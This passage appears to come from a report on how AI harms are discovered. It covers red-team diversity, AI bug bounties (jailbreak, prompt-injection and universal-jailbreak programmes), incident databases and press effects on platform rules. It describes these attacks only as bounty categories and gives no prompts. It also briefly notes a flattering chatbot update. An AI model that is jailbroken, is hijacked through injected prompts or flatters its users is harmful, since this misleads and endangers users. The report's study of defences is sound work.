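Instructions thus seem able to replace varied recruits for part of the work. When Weidinger and colleagues told testers to target a particular group, outsiders did roughly as well as the group's members, at least with familiar American prejudices. Instructions seem less able to replace group members as judges, since the annotators differed even when applying the same written rules. The study also did not test instructions on their own, because the researchers had recruited a diverse team as well.

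Someone also has to know about a harm before it can go into the instructions. When IMDA asked specialists to name the most important kinds of bias in their countries, those from India added caste to the shared list and those from South Korea added physical appearance. Weidinger and colleagues note that their template could just as easily use "caste" in place of "race", but someone has to think of making that change.

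A language model could also imitate varied testers. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) tried this in automated red teaming by writing attacks from the point of view of invented people, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. When the system used only the personas of ordinary users, its attacks were more varied than the baseline method's but succeeded less often. That might still suit a company looking for unfamiliar failures, as long as something other than another model checks what the attacks produce.

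*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public events. One interviewee, who was used to security work, complained that much AI red teaming only looks for ordinary problems that a company should have checked for before release. He thought red teams should look for problems the organisation hasn't considered. Detailed instructions make that harder because they direct testers to problems it has already considered. At the public events, people could test only systems that companies had already built and had no direct say in the design of new ones.

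In the comparison of topics, advice and recommendations made up 30% of what users flagged but at most about 1% of any red team's conversations. Many of these users may have flagged an answer because it was unhelpful rather than harmful. But if harmful advice is common in ordinary use, none of the three red teams was well placed to find it, including the one whose organisers recruited for diversity.

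### What the work costs testers

In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants' distress rose sharply during the session (d = 1.08, a large effect), as did their negative feelings in general. They also came away thinking that others saw their group less favorably, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants. Those five had reactions that included a pounding heart, shame and a fear that their future might not turn out well. No one later reported sustained distress.

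Most participants nevertheless wanted to continue. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short, and some took pride in helping to protect others from the same treatment. One said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Even failed attacks could hurt, because participants had to keep presenting themselves as inferior to provoke the chatbot. But some found the chatbot's refusals comforting.

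The study can't show that insiders suffer more than other testers, because it had no outsiders. Distress also appeared in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, where about 39% of students at the Punjab site used the mental health counsellor the organisers had paid for. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, generally enjoyed the task, and Ganguli and colleagues had encouraged them to choose topics they felt able to handle. People asked to spend 45 minutes on the prejudice that has hurt them most can't choose their topic in that way.

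Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that the work could harm them. This was sensible, but it means that even a team recruited for its experience of a prejudice may lack the people that prejudice has hurt most.

### What happened to the findings

None of these studies follows an individual finding through to a fix. Ganguli and colleagues come closest, because Anthropic used its crowdworkers' choices in training. At each step of a conversation, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define "harmful". It used these choices to train a second model that scores answers. It then used the scores either to keep the least harmful of 16 generated answers or to train the chatbot to earn better scores. Both methods made the largest model harder to attack.

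A few prolific workers may therefore have considerably influenced what Anthropic's early chatbots treated as harmful. Nobody can check whether a different group would have produced a different chatbot, because the data are anonymous and Anthropic did not train a second version on another group's choices.

IMDA planned to turn the data from its 2024 challenge into benchmarks, so that later tests would reflect its testers' concerns. That still wouldn't show whether any company had fixed a particular bias, or had fixed one sooner because of who reported it.

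A company could test whether testers' backgrounds change what they find by giving the same model to several teams with different backgrounds but the same instructions, time and pay. A mixed panel could judge the results without knowing which team produced them, and the company could then record what it decided about each one and how long any fix took. Outside researchers could do everything except the last step, which depends on records only the company has.

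## What bug bounties pay researchers to report

A company picks its own red teamers, but almost anyone can look for flaws under a public bug bounty. The company still influences what people look for by announcing in advance which flaws it will pay for and how much.

### How a bounty works

Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's public bug bounty follows the usual procedure. A researcher reads the scope, which covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, then tests the product and submits a report. The report must include steps for reproducing the flaw, and Anthropic doesn't pay if its staff can't reproduce it. If several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first, and it makes a single payment for flaws that share an underlying cause. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to address confirmed flaws "to the extent feasible".

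The size of the payment depends on severity. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, cover attacks that misuse a feature, such as flooding Google Maps with fake reviews. Staff rate an attack's impact, which includes loss of privacy or money and the number of users at risk, and its probability, which depends on what an attacker would need to succeed. A report that rates high on both earns up to $13,337, one that rates medium on both earns $1,337, and one that rates low on both earns only a public credit.

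These rules affect which problems researchers look for. A researcher with two free weeks could look for a way to make Google's Gemini app alter a stranger's account, for which Google pays up to $20,000. Or they could document how the app talks to people with eating disorders and submit the results through a feedback button, without being paid.

Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy, and many other companies make similar "safe harbor" promises. Someone who tests a product outside the scope may lose this legal protection as well as the payment. It is not known how many researchers change their plans for either reason.

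### What AI vendors accept and refuse

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products, from model developers to makers of coding assistants. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. The earliest mention was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty.

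A company may act on a report about AI even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI in its policy, but it has fixed a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run their own code.

Where policies did name particular flaws, the researchers counted how often vendors accepted or refused them. These are some of the counts.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Refused |
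|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Exceeding one's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The last three types account for 26 of the 46 refusals in the full count, but only 14 of the 94 acceptances. Vendors are much more willing to accept reports about stolen data or a copied model than reports about the model's output.

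The numbers are small, though, and the categories overlap. A jailbreak that gets a model to reveal a customer's records could count as jailbreaking or as access to data, and researchers are more likely to be paid if they report it as the latter. "Harmful or insecure output" also seems to cover both models that write dangerous or abusive text and apps that handle a model's output carelessly, for instance by running code from it. The second problem is an ordinary security flaw, so the ten acceptances may overstate how many vendors want reports of harmful text.

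The main difference in how bounties treat flaws is whether they pay for them at all. The amounts vary less. Of 33 bounties that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### How the scope compares with public incidents

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 events from the AI Incident Database, which they linked to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs crafted to fool a model, but these and similar attacks accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

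The gap between 41% and 5% is real but smaller than it looks. The 41% describes incidents at 47 vendors, while the 5% covers all 264 vendors, most of which don't mention AI. Five per cent of 264 is about 13 companies, more than a quarter of the 48 that do mention it. The exact share of incidents is also doubtful, because the study elsewhere gives 47% for two narrower categories that should fit inside the 41%.

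Counting companies also gives a small start-up the same weight as OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of company mentions in these incidents, and for 26% of those concerning misinformation, which its bounty excluded. That exclusion probably matters more than the same exclusion by dozens of small vendors.

The incidents come mostly from the press, which may be more likely to cover misinformation because it is public and often political. A company can fix a data leak quietly, so that it never becomes an incident. Outsiders also can't see most of what companies do about harmful content through their own testing or private bounties. The comparison therefore shows that vendors pay for reports of different problems from those that make the news, but not that they leave the newsworthy problems unfixed.

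### OpenAI's rules since 2023

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on April 11, 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, which put the content of prompts and answers "strictly out of scope" unless it also caused a verifiable security problem. OpenAI reasoned that safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often needed substantial research. It asked people to report them on a separate form and did not pay for those reports.

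OpenAI also forbade researchers to publish the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, called this shortsighted, because a flaw that OpenAI chose not to fix could still endanger people who didn't know about it. By March 2026, OpenAI had paid for 409 security flaws through the bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

That month OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as security flaws. It covers prompt injections that take control of a user's AI agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. It also covers ways around account bans and answers that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason.

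An agent hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. This gives the staff who check reports a clear test that allows for a model's variable behaviour. But the test measures reliability, which can be a poor guide to total harm. An attack that works on one attempt in five would fail the test, yet an attacker who tried it once on each of 1,000 users would harm about 200 of them.

General jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for other flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 had a clear remedy, since OpenAI could restore the previous version. But a researcher would have struggled to show a direct path to user harm, because flattery rarely causes harm directly enough to demonstrate in a report.

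OpenAI's top reward is $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must include recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The requirement to recommend mitigations probably favours engineers, because a counsellor might recognise a dangerous answer to someone in an abusive relationship without knowing how OpenAI should change the model.

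### Private bounties for dangerous content

OpenAI does pay for jailbreaks when they concern biological weapons, and it pays far more. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in biology and chemistry. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off the moderation system. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.

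OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, more than six times the maximum for its public safety bounty. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Under the April terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding.

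Anthropic has a similar division between public and private programmes. Its public bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as weapons and hacking. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (May 2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later that month, Anthropic also began accepting universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums, if the jailbreaks could reveal information about biological threats.

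These programmes give a vague problem a clear test of success. When Anthropic tested a prototype of the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, it gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all of them in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. A later challenge, in February 2025, drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

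In July 2026 Anthropic invited researchers to report jailbreaks that got its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The company had just put the model back into service after a jailbreak incident. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the incident had shown that the industry had no consistent way of judging such flaws. This public failure seems to have prompted the new channel for reports.

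Anthropic also proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for these jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the attacker's abilities scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been dangerous, but one that lets a model find it today scores 0 because every security scanner can already do so.

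This works well for hacking, but it would work badly for harassment or bad medical advice, which can do harm without giving an expert attacker a new ability.

### Google's different approach

Google sorts reports mostly by what happens to the victim. Under its abuse rules, it pays for reports of a prompt injection that changes someone's account without their knowledge, but not for reports of a jailbreak that produces false or offensive content in the researcher's own session. Google (2023) also excluded harmful answers if people could already find the information online.

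In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into their own bounty programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The highest reward is for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues do not qualify on their own. Google said a bounty was the wrong format for problems with content and directed people to the feedback tools in its products. It wants those reports to include the model and the context, which staff need to study a bad answer.

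Feedback tools are open to many more people than bounties are. But users aren't paid for their feedback, and they usually have less reason than bounty hunters to spend a week finding out how often a problem occurs.

### Whether harmful content suits a bounty

Vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave several reasons for refusing AI reports. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that researchers couldn't reproduce the flaw reliably. Four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't fix such flaws directly.

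OpenAI made the last of these arguments in 2023. It is mostly true of language models, but it applies equally to prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix. Vendors accepted prompt injection ten times and refused it four times. A report can still alert a company to a gap in its defences.

Google states in its rules that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features" when it introduces a programme that pays researchers to report such risks. It argues that it often shouldn't disable the feature, so it needs protection against large-scale misuse. Piao and colleagues cite the statement as a reason vendors give for refusing reports about content, but in context it shows that a vendor may pay for reports of a flaw that is inherent to its product.

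Google also told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a sensible reason not to pay for a rude joke that someone worked hard to get, but a poor one when the user is the person harmed, as when a chatbot encourages someone to starve. It also doesn't apply to jailbreaks involving weapons, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently agree, since they pay for those jailbreaks.

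A researcher could address the objection about reproducibility by submitting 200 prompts and the share that produced a harmful answer, so that the company could rerun the set. The objection is still fair for a single strange answer that never appears again. OpenAI's 50% rule already allows for flaws that may appear only some of the time. A bounty for harmful content could set a lower threshold for more serious harms.

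The objection about cost is harder to answer. In Singapore's 2024 red-teaming challenge, 54 specialists found 1,335 biased answers that annotators accepted. At $200 each, the lowest reward in OpenAI's first bounty, these would have cost $267,000. Many were probably versions of the same problem, but staff would have to decide which ones without a faulty line of code to compare. AI has also increased the number of reports. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used software, paused new submissions because it had received too many AI-generated reports.

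Reviewers also have to decide whether each answer is harmful, and in ordinary red-team conversations they often disagree. In a bounty program, those disagreements become disputes about payment. The weapons bounties reduce this problem because the company writes the questions and decides beforehand what counts as an answer.

Bounties can thus handle some harmful content, if the company knows what it is looking for and can recognise it in a short test. It won't know to look for an insult in a dialect that none of its staff speak, and a short test won't reveal a user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

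### Bounties for bias

Twitter tried a bounty for finding bias in 2021. It gave entrants the code it used to crop photographs in users' feeds and asked them to show whom it might harm. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500. He used another AI system to make small changes to artificial faces and measured how the cropping model's scores changed. The model tended to score faces higher when they looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

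Anyone with the code for Twitter's cropping model could repeat the comparison, which is good evidence against the claim that nobody can reproduce bias reliably. The case is weaker evidence on whether a bounty leads to a fix, because Twitter had already studied the model itself and begun showing whole photographs instead. Access to the code also made the work much easier than it would be with a chatbot whose model is private.

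Later examples are scarce. The US Department of Defense opened a bounty for finding bias in large language models in January 2024. Piao and colleagues found that some vendors introduced prices that year for reports of bias or misuse of generated content, and that the travel company Skyscanner gave researchers a sample query for "AI Bias Testing". Skyscanner could tell researchers what to look for because its assistant has a fairly narrow purpose. A general chatbot could show bias in almost any conversation, so its maker would have to choose which kinds of bias to pay for, or accept far more reports.

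### What companies have paid for

Of the three companies, Google publishes the most about its payments. In the first year of its AI bounties, it received more than 150 reports and paid over $55,000, or roughly $370 per report received (Google, 2025). One report in six, or about 25 in total, led to "key improvements". Google's wider abuse programme, which then included AI flaws, paid more than $290,000 in 2024 for over 250 valid reports.

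Invited researchers earned far more per report. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an AI hacking event in Tokyo that brought in over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, an average of about $5,700. The totals don't show whether the researchers were more skilled, the flaws were more serious or Google paid more for similar flaws.

Neither these figures nor OpenAI's count of 409 security flaws is broken down by type of harm. The $55,000 from Anthropic's 2025 challenge is an exception only because that challenge covered a single subject. No company appears to publish its bounty reports, payments and fixes by type of harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google's 25 or so improvements came mainly from reports of leaked data, hijacked accounts or something else, or how many reports Google rejected because they concerned what the model had said.

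## How harms reach the news and the incident databases

A bounty report often stays between the researcher and the company. Harms become public when a victim complains on social media, a lawyer files a suit or an academic publishes a test. A journalist may then write about the harm, and three databases collect such stories. Ofcom suggests that red teams consult past incidents, and those that do will mostly find the ones in these databases.

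### The three main databases

Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most sources are news articles, but people also submit court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors check each submission and decide whether it describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. They learned from the AIID's correspondence with contributors that most submit stories they happen to read rather than searching for incidents.

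The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. In May 2024 it had 905 entries and the AIID had 657, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. The repository also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Because it covers controversies, it includes disputes that might not count as incidents elsewhere, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator. It defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, so even a serious harm doesn't qualify if it stays private.

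The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger and uses software instead of volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then read summaries of the events tagged as AI-related, about 1,000 a day, and sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. They check each decision against the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards this leaves each day, about 10 in one place and about 30 in another. It is still developing a way for the public to submit reports.

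All three databases depend heavily on English-language sources. The eight outlets that had supplied the most reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) by May 2024, led by the *Guardian*, all publish mainly in English. Some contributors now use translation software to find other stories, and the AIID has offered its titles and menus in Spanish. AIAAIC's records don't allow the same count of outlets, but 47% of its entries concerned the US alone. Until November 2024, the OECD used a classifier that worked on English-language articles, as described in its *Event Registry data*. The classifier recognised incidents well, but it identified the type of harm correctly in only 57% of test examples. The OECD has been relabelling the older entries with its newer method. Until it finishes, comparisons of harm types over time may partly reflect the change of method.

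### A few people submit most reports

Opening a database to everyone hasn't produced a broad group of contributors. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's 657 incidents. One of them, Daniel Atherton, an author of the database's editorial guide, had submitted 149. By 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors.

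The interests of these few people can therefore influence which harms look common. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and found seven about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They warned that a small team of editors had submitted many of these reports, so the cluster might reflect what the team was looking for.

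The number of reports attached to an incident is an unreliable measure of press attention, because a single prolific submitter often adds many of them. Incidents in the study had between one and 58 reports, and the database's founders had hoped that the number would indicate public interest. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding reports when new articles no longer contained anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An incident with 30 reports may therefore have had less coverage than one with five.

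### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone can detect it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises it as a failure of AI.
- **Recording:** someone creates a record of it, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
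- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes. This harm is hard to detect because each applicant sees only their own refusal. The pattern appears only in data on many applicants, which the lender has and the applicants don't. Someone who gets a shocking answer from a chatbot, by contrast, sees the failure immediately.

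The applicants may also not know that a model was involved, and may blame the bank's staff or their own finances. Harm from deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio of real people, is much easier to attribute to AI. In about 9% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, the database named neither the developer nor the user of the system. Deepfakes were involved in 80% of these, where people could tell that AI was involved without knowing whose it was.

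A chatbot user can save a screenshot, but a lender may replace its model and discard the old scores. But a missing record doesn't always keep a case out of the news. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. Reports said investigators had not recovered any of the images, but parents wrote to one another, organised meetings and demanded action. The incident became one of the most documented in the AI Incident Database. Parents with less free time, or in a town with no local reporters, would probably have had more trouble getting attention.

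Whether people disclose an incident depends on what they gain or lose by doing so. A company that discovers its own failure usually has little reason to publicise it, and few laws require it to. Governments may suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. Richards and colleagues note that journalists tend to publish the more surprising or controversial stories that reach them, so an unfair credit score may get less coverage than a viral chatbot answer.

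Even a published story can fail to reach a database. If a local Khmer-language newspaper reports unfair lending without mentioning AI, an AIID contributor is unlikely to read it, and the OECD's news service has no AI-related term to tag. The story may also not meet a database's definition of an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to treat a statistical disparity as an "issue", a separate category for hazards and general concerns, unless a source identifies particular events. AIAAIC requires an incident to be "sudden", which can exclude slow harms. The OECD's definition fits slow harms better because it allows a series of events.

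### Why the biases multiply

Each filter acts only on the harms that passed the one before it. The share that reaches the database is therefore the product of the six pass rates:

share recorded = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Mengesha and colleagues say that the biases compound in this way but don't estimate the rates. The rates below are only illustrative and compare 1,000 viral chatbot failures with 1,000 slow harms in a language that the international press rarely covers.

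| Filter | Viral failures: pass rate | Viral failures remaining | Slow harms: pass rate | Slow harms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 810 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Recording | 0.9 | 729 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 583 | 0.2 | 9 |
| Capture | 0.9 | 525 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Scope | 1.0 | 525 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The database would contain about 525 of the viral failures and one or two of the slow harms. Someone who compared the entries would conclude that the viral failures were more than 360 times as common, although there were 1,000 of each. The gap comes from several filters combined. Even at capture, where the difference is biggest, viral failures are only four and a half times as likely to get through.

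Better databases would still miss most of the slow harms, because people don't notice them, don't connect them with AI or don't tell a reporter. If the database captured every published report of these harms, the number recorded would rise only from about one to seven.

One disadvantage can lower several of the rates. Someone who speaks a language that gets little coverage may have trouble finding an expert to examine the system, a journalist to report the story and a database contributor who can read it. Researchers can't estimate the rates from the database, because it contains only the harms that passed every filter.

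### What the databases miss

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC databases involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They warn that the databases are unlikely to capture chronic harms, such as the loss of critical thinking and the declining value of human creative work, because both define an incident as a single event.

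This gap could affect one of Li and colleagues' main results, that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 of the 499 incidents. But they point out that some of the missing harms, including psychological addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users. A company that set its priorities from these incidents would have good reason to work on deepfakes and fraud, but could easily underestimate the danger to its own users.

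Some people hide their use of AI. A student who submits a chatbot's essay or an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work won't want to report it, even if the result harms someone. Li and colleagues expect such cases to be common but rarely recorded in the databases. They also expect few reports of problems that companies find during design and testing, because companies have little incentive to publish them.

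Coverage also varies by country. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 424 entries for the US and 21 for India, which has about four times as many people. Some of the difference must reflect where companies had deployed AI, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. Agarwal and Nene also found few entries on infrastructure, such as telecommunications and electricity supply, compared with consumer products. Atherton and McGregor say that the AIID probably under-represents harms to marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations. They caution that an absence of records doesn't mean a country or industry has had no incidents.

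### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

News coverage might also prompt people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves. One prominent story could then lead to more reports of similar harms, while an equally common harm without such a story stayed obscure. This is plausible, but a rising count of incidents doesn't prove that it happens. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count also rises when more people use a system, or when the system does harm more often per use.

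Reports about chatbots and self-harm show how hard it is to separate these causes. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, after several deaths had received wide coverage. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people; the others were safety tests or broader stories.

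They also used OpenAI's published figures and other sources to estimate how often this happened in the US. By their estimate, conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of database entries rose sixfold.

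These estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The number of conversations tripled, so the estimates do not show how much of the rise in entries came from publicity. They do show that entries can increase while a product becomes safer per use. Total harm can still grow, as it did by this estimate. News coverage of AI is growing too. The OECD has noted that incidents seem to get more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

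### What the news catches, and what it counts too often

Despite these biases, media reports are probably a better basis for a database than companies' own disclosures. The OECD says in *AI Incidents* that it starts with media reports because many incidents are never disclosed publicly. Richards and colleagues found that only about 3% of the 163 AIID reports tagged as incident responses were official statements volunteered by a developer or the organisation using the system.

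News reports also reveal failures that the organisations involved have little reason to announce themselves. *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, and its publisher blamed an outside supplier. In another AIID case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made significantly more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adjust the model.

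Other harms appear in the databases more often than they should. Li and colleagues suspect that deepfake impersonations are among them, because they are sensational and easy to understand. The OECD's software can also count the same event several times, since it adds articles to an event for only four days. If a family sues months later and the event returns to the news, the software may count it as a second incident.

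Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for entries about chatbots and self-harm and found 85 for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, only four individual cases remained.

The software sometimes records an event that wasn't harmful. The entry *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (OECD, 2025) concerns an automatic system that safely landed an aircraft after it lost cabin pressure. The event is classified as an incident only because the AI-generated explanation stretches the definition to cover the prevention of harm.

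Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. This is convincing for bad chatbot answers, which they estimate run into the millions, but less so for rare, widely reported events such as deaths, where duplicate entries could outnumber the cases the press missed.

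## How press pressure changed the rules of social media platforms

News coverage may influence what companies fix as well as what the databases record. The public evidence covering the longest period comes from social media. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have published rules for their users since the 2000s and have changed them hundreds of times. An archive described by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, keeps the old versions, so researchers can compare each change with the news at the time. AI companies have published rules for their models for only a few years, and a model's behaviour can change without any change in the rules.

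People who worked at the platforms have long said that press coverage influenced the rules. Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018), which draws on interviews with executives and moderators, lists media coverage as one of several outside influences, along with government requests and pressure from other groups.

### Measuring the effect of bad press

Nahema Marchal and six colleagues tried to measure this influence in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance* (2024). One of them, Katzenbach, believed this was the first large-scale attempt (*New Article about 17Y of Platform Governance Changes and Media Reporting*, 2024). The team collected 19,560 articles about the three platforms from 26 US and UK news outlets, published between January 2005 and January 2021. A program classified about a third of the articles as negative, most of them about Facebook. Its ratings of tone matched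 human readers' about 80% of the time.

The archive supplied 252 policy changes between 2007 and early 2021, of which Facebook made 126, Twitter 90 and YouTube 36. The researchers ignored cosmetic edits. They then modelled the time between each platform's successive changes.

The model's results are hazard ratios, which show how a platform's chance of changing its rules in the coming week varies with a given factor. A ratio of 2 means the factor is associated with double the chance, 0.5 means half, and 1 means no difference.

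| Factor since the platform's last change | Hazard ratio | Rate of rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative coverage of the platform | 1.06 | 6% higher per unit |
| Non-negative coverage of the platform | 0.97 | 3% lower per unit |
| Total news coverage | 0.98 | 2% lower per unit |
| News of regulatory action against the platform | 0.87 | 13% lower per unit |
| A competitor changed its rules | 0.68 | 32% lower |

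The measure of negative coverage is a running total of articles since the last change, so a unit is presumably one article. The 6% increases compound, so ten units multiply the rate of policy changes by about 1.8 (1.06^10 ≈ 1.79). Facebook changed one of its policies about every six weeks on average, and at 1.8 times that rate the interval would be a little under three and a half weeks.

Surprisingly, regulators and competitors seem to slow rule changes down. A company negotiating with a regulator might wait for the outcome before rewriting its terms. The result could also come partly from how the researchers counted, because regulatory news and competitors' changes accumulate the longer a platform goes without a change of its own. Long gaps could therefore make both factors look like causes of delay.

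The effect of negative coverage was strongest in the first three months after a platform's previous change and lasted until about week 32. After that, more bad press was associated with fewer changes, although this estimate is less certain. The model assumes that each factor has a constant proportional effect, which does not hold in these data, so 1.06 is only a rough average. It is also least informative about the longest gaps between changes, which matter most to anyone worried about neglected harms.

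The study can't prove that bad press caused the changes. The researchers found that rule changes didn't lead to more bad press over the next one to four weeks, but a disaster on a platform could produce both the headlines and a new rule that the company would have written anyway.

The more serious limitation is that the researchers recorded when the rules changed but not whether the change addressed the criticism. If newspapers attacked Facebook over hate speech and it then rewrote its privacy policy or relaxed its hate-speech rules, either would count as a change. For YouTube, the data covered only the terms of service and privacy policy, not the community guidelines that say what people may post. Articles that specifically criticised a platform's policies and strategy also had no stronger effect than negative coverage in general. The study is therefore good evidence that rules change sooner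 after bad press, but not that the harms in the news get fixed sooner than others.

### Public shocks

Histories of particular disputes can show what a company changed and who had asked for it. In *Public Platforms* (2016), Ananny and Gillespie use the term "public shock" for an incident that draws widespread criticism, calls a platform's basic workings into question and puts pressure on its owners to act differently. They argue that the owners often respond by making an exception, suspending their usual practice in certain circumstances and otherwise carrying on as before.

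The main example is the taxi app Uber. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway, and Uber's pricing algorithm reportedly more than doubled many fares. After complaints from users and the press, Uber halted the increases on November 1. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to cap prices in emergencies, and it applied the cap throughout the US but not abroad. That December, two years after the complaints in New York, people fleeing the area around a hostage-taking in Sydney faced fares of up to four times the normal level.

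Ananny and Gillespie argue that outcries are a poor way to govern a platform. They usually concern one company and one incident, and they fade once the company responds or reporters move on. They may also release frustration that could otherwise have built support for lasting regulation. Because each user sees a different version of a platform, it is hard for anyone to tell how many others have the same problem, so a single striking incident often has to represent all the similar ones.

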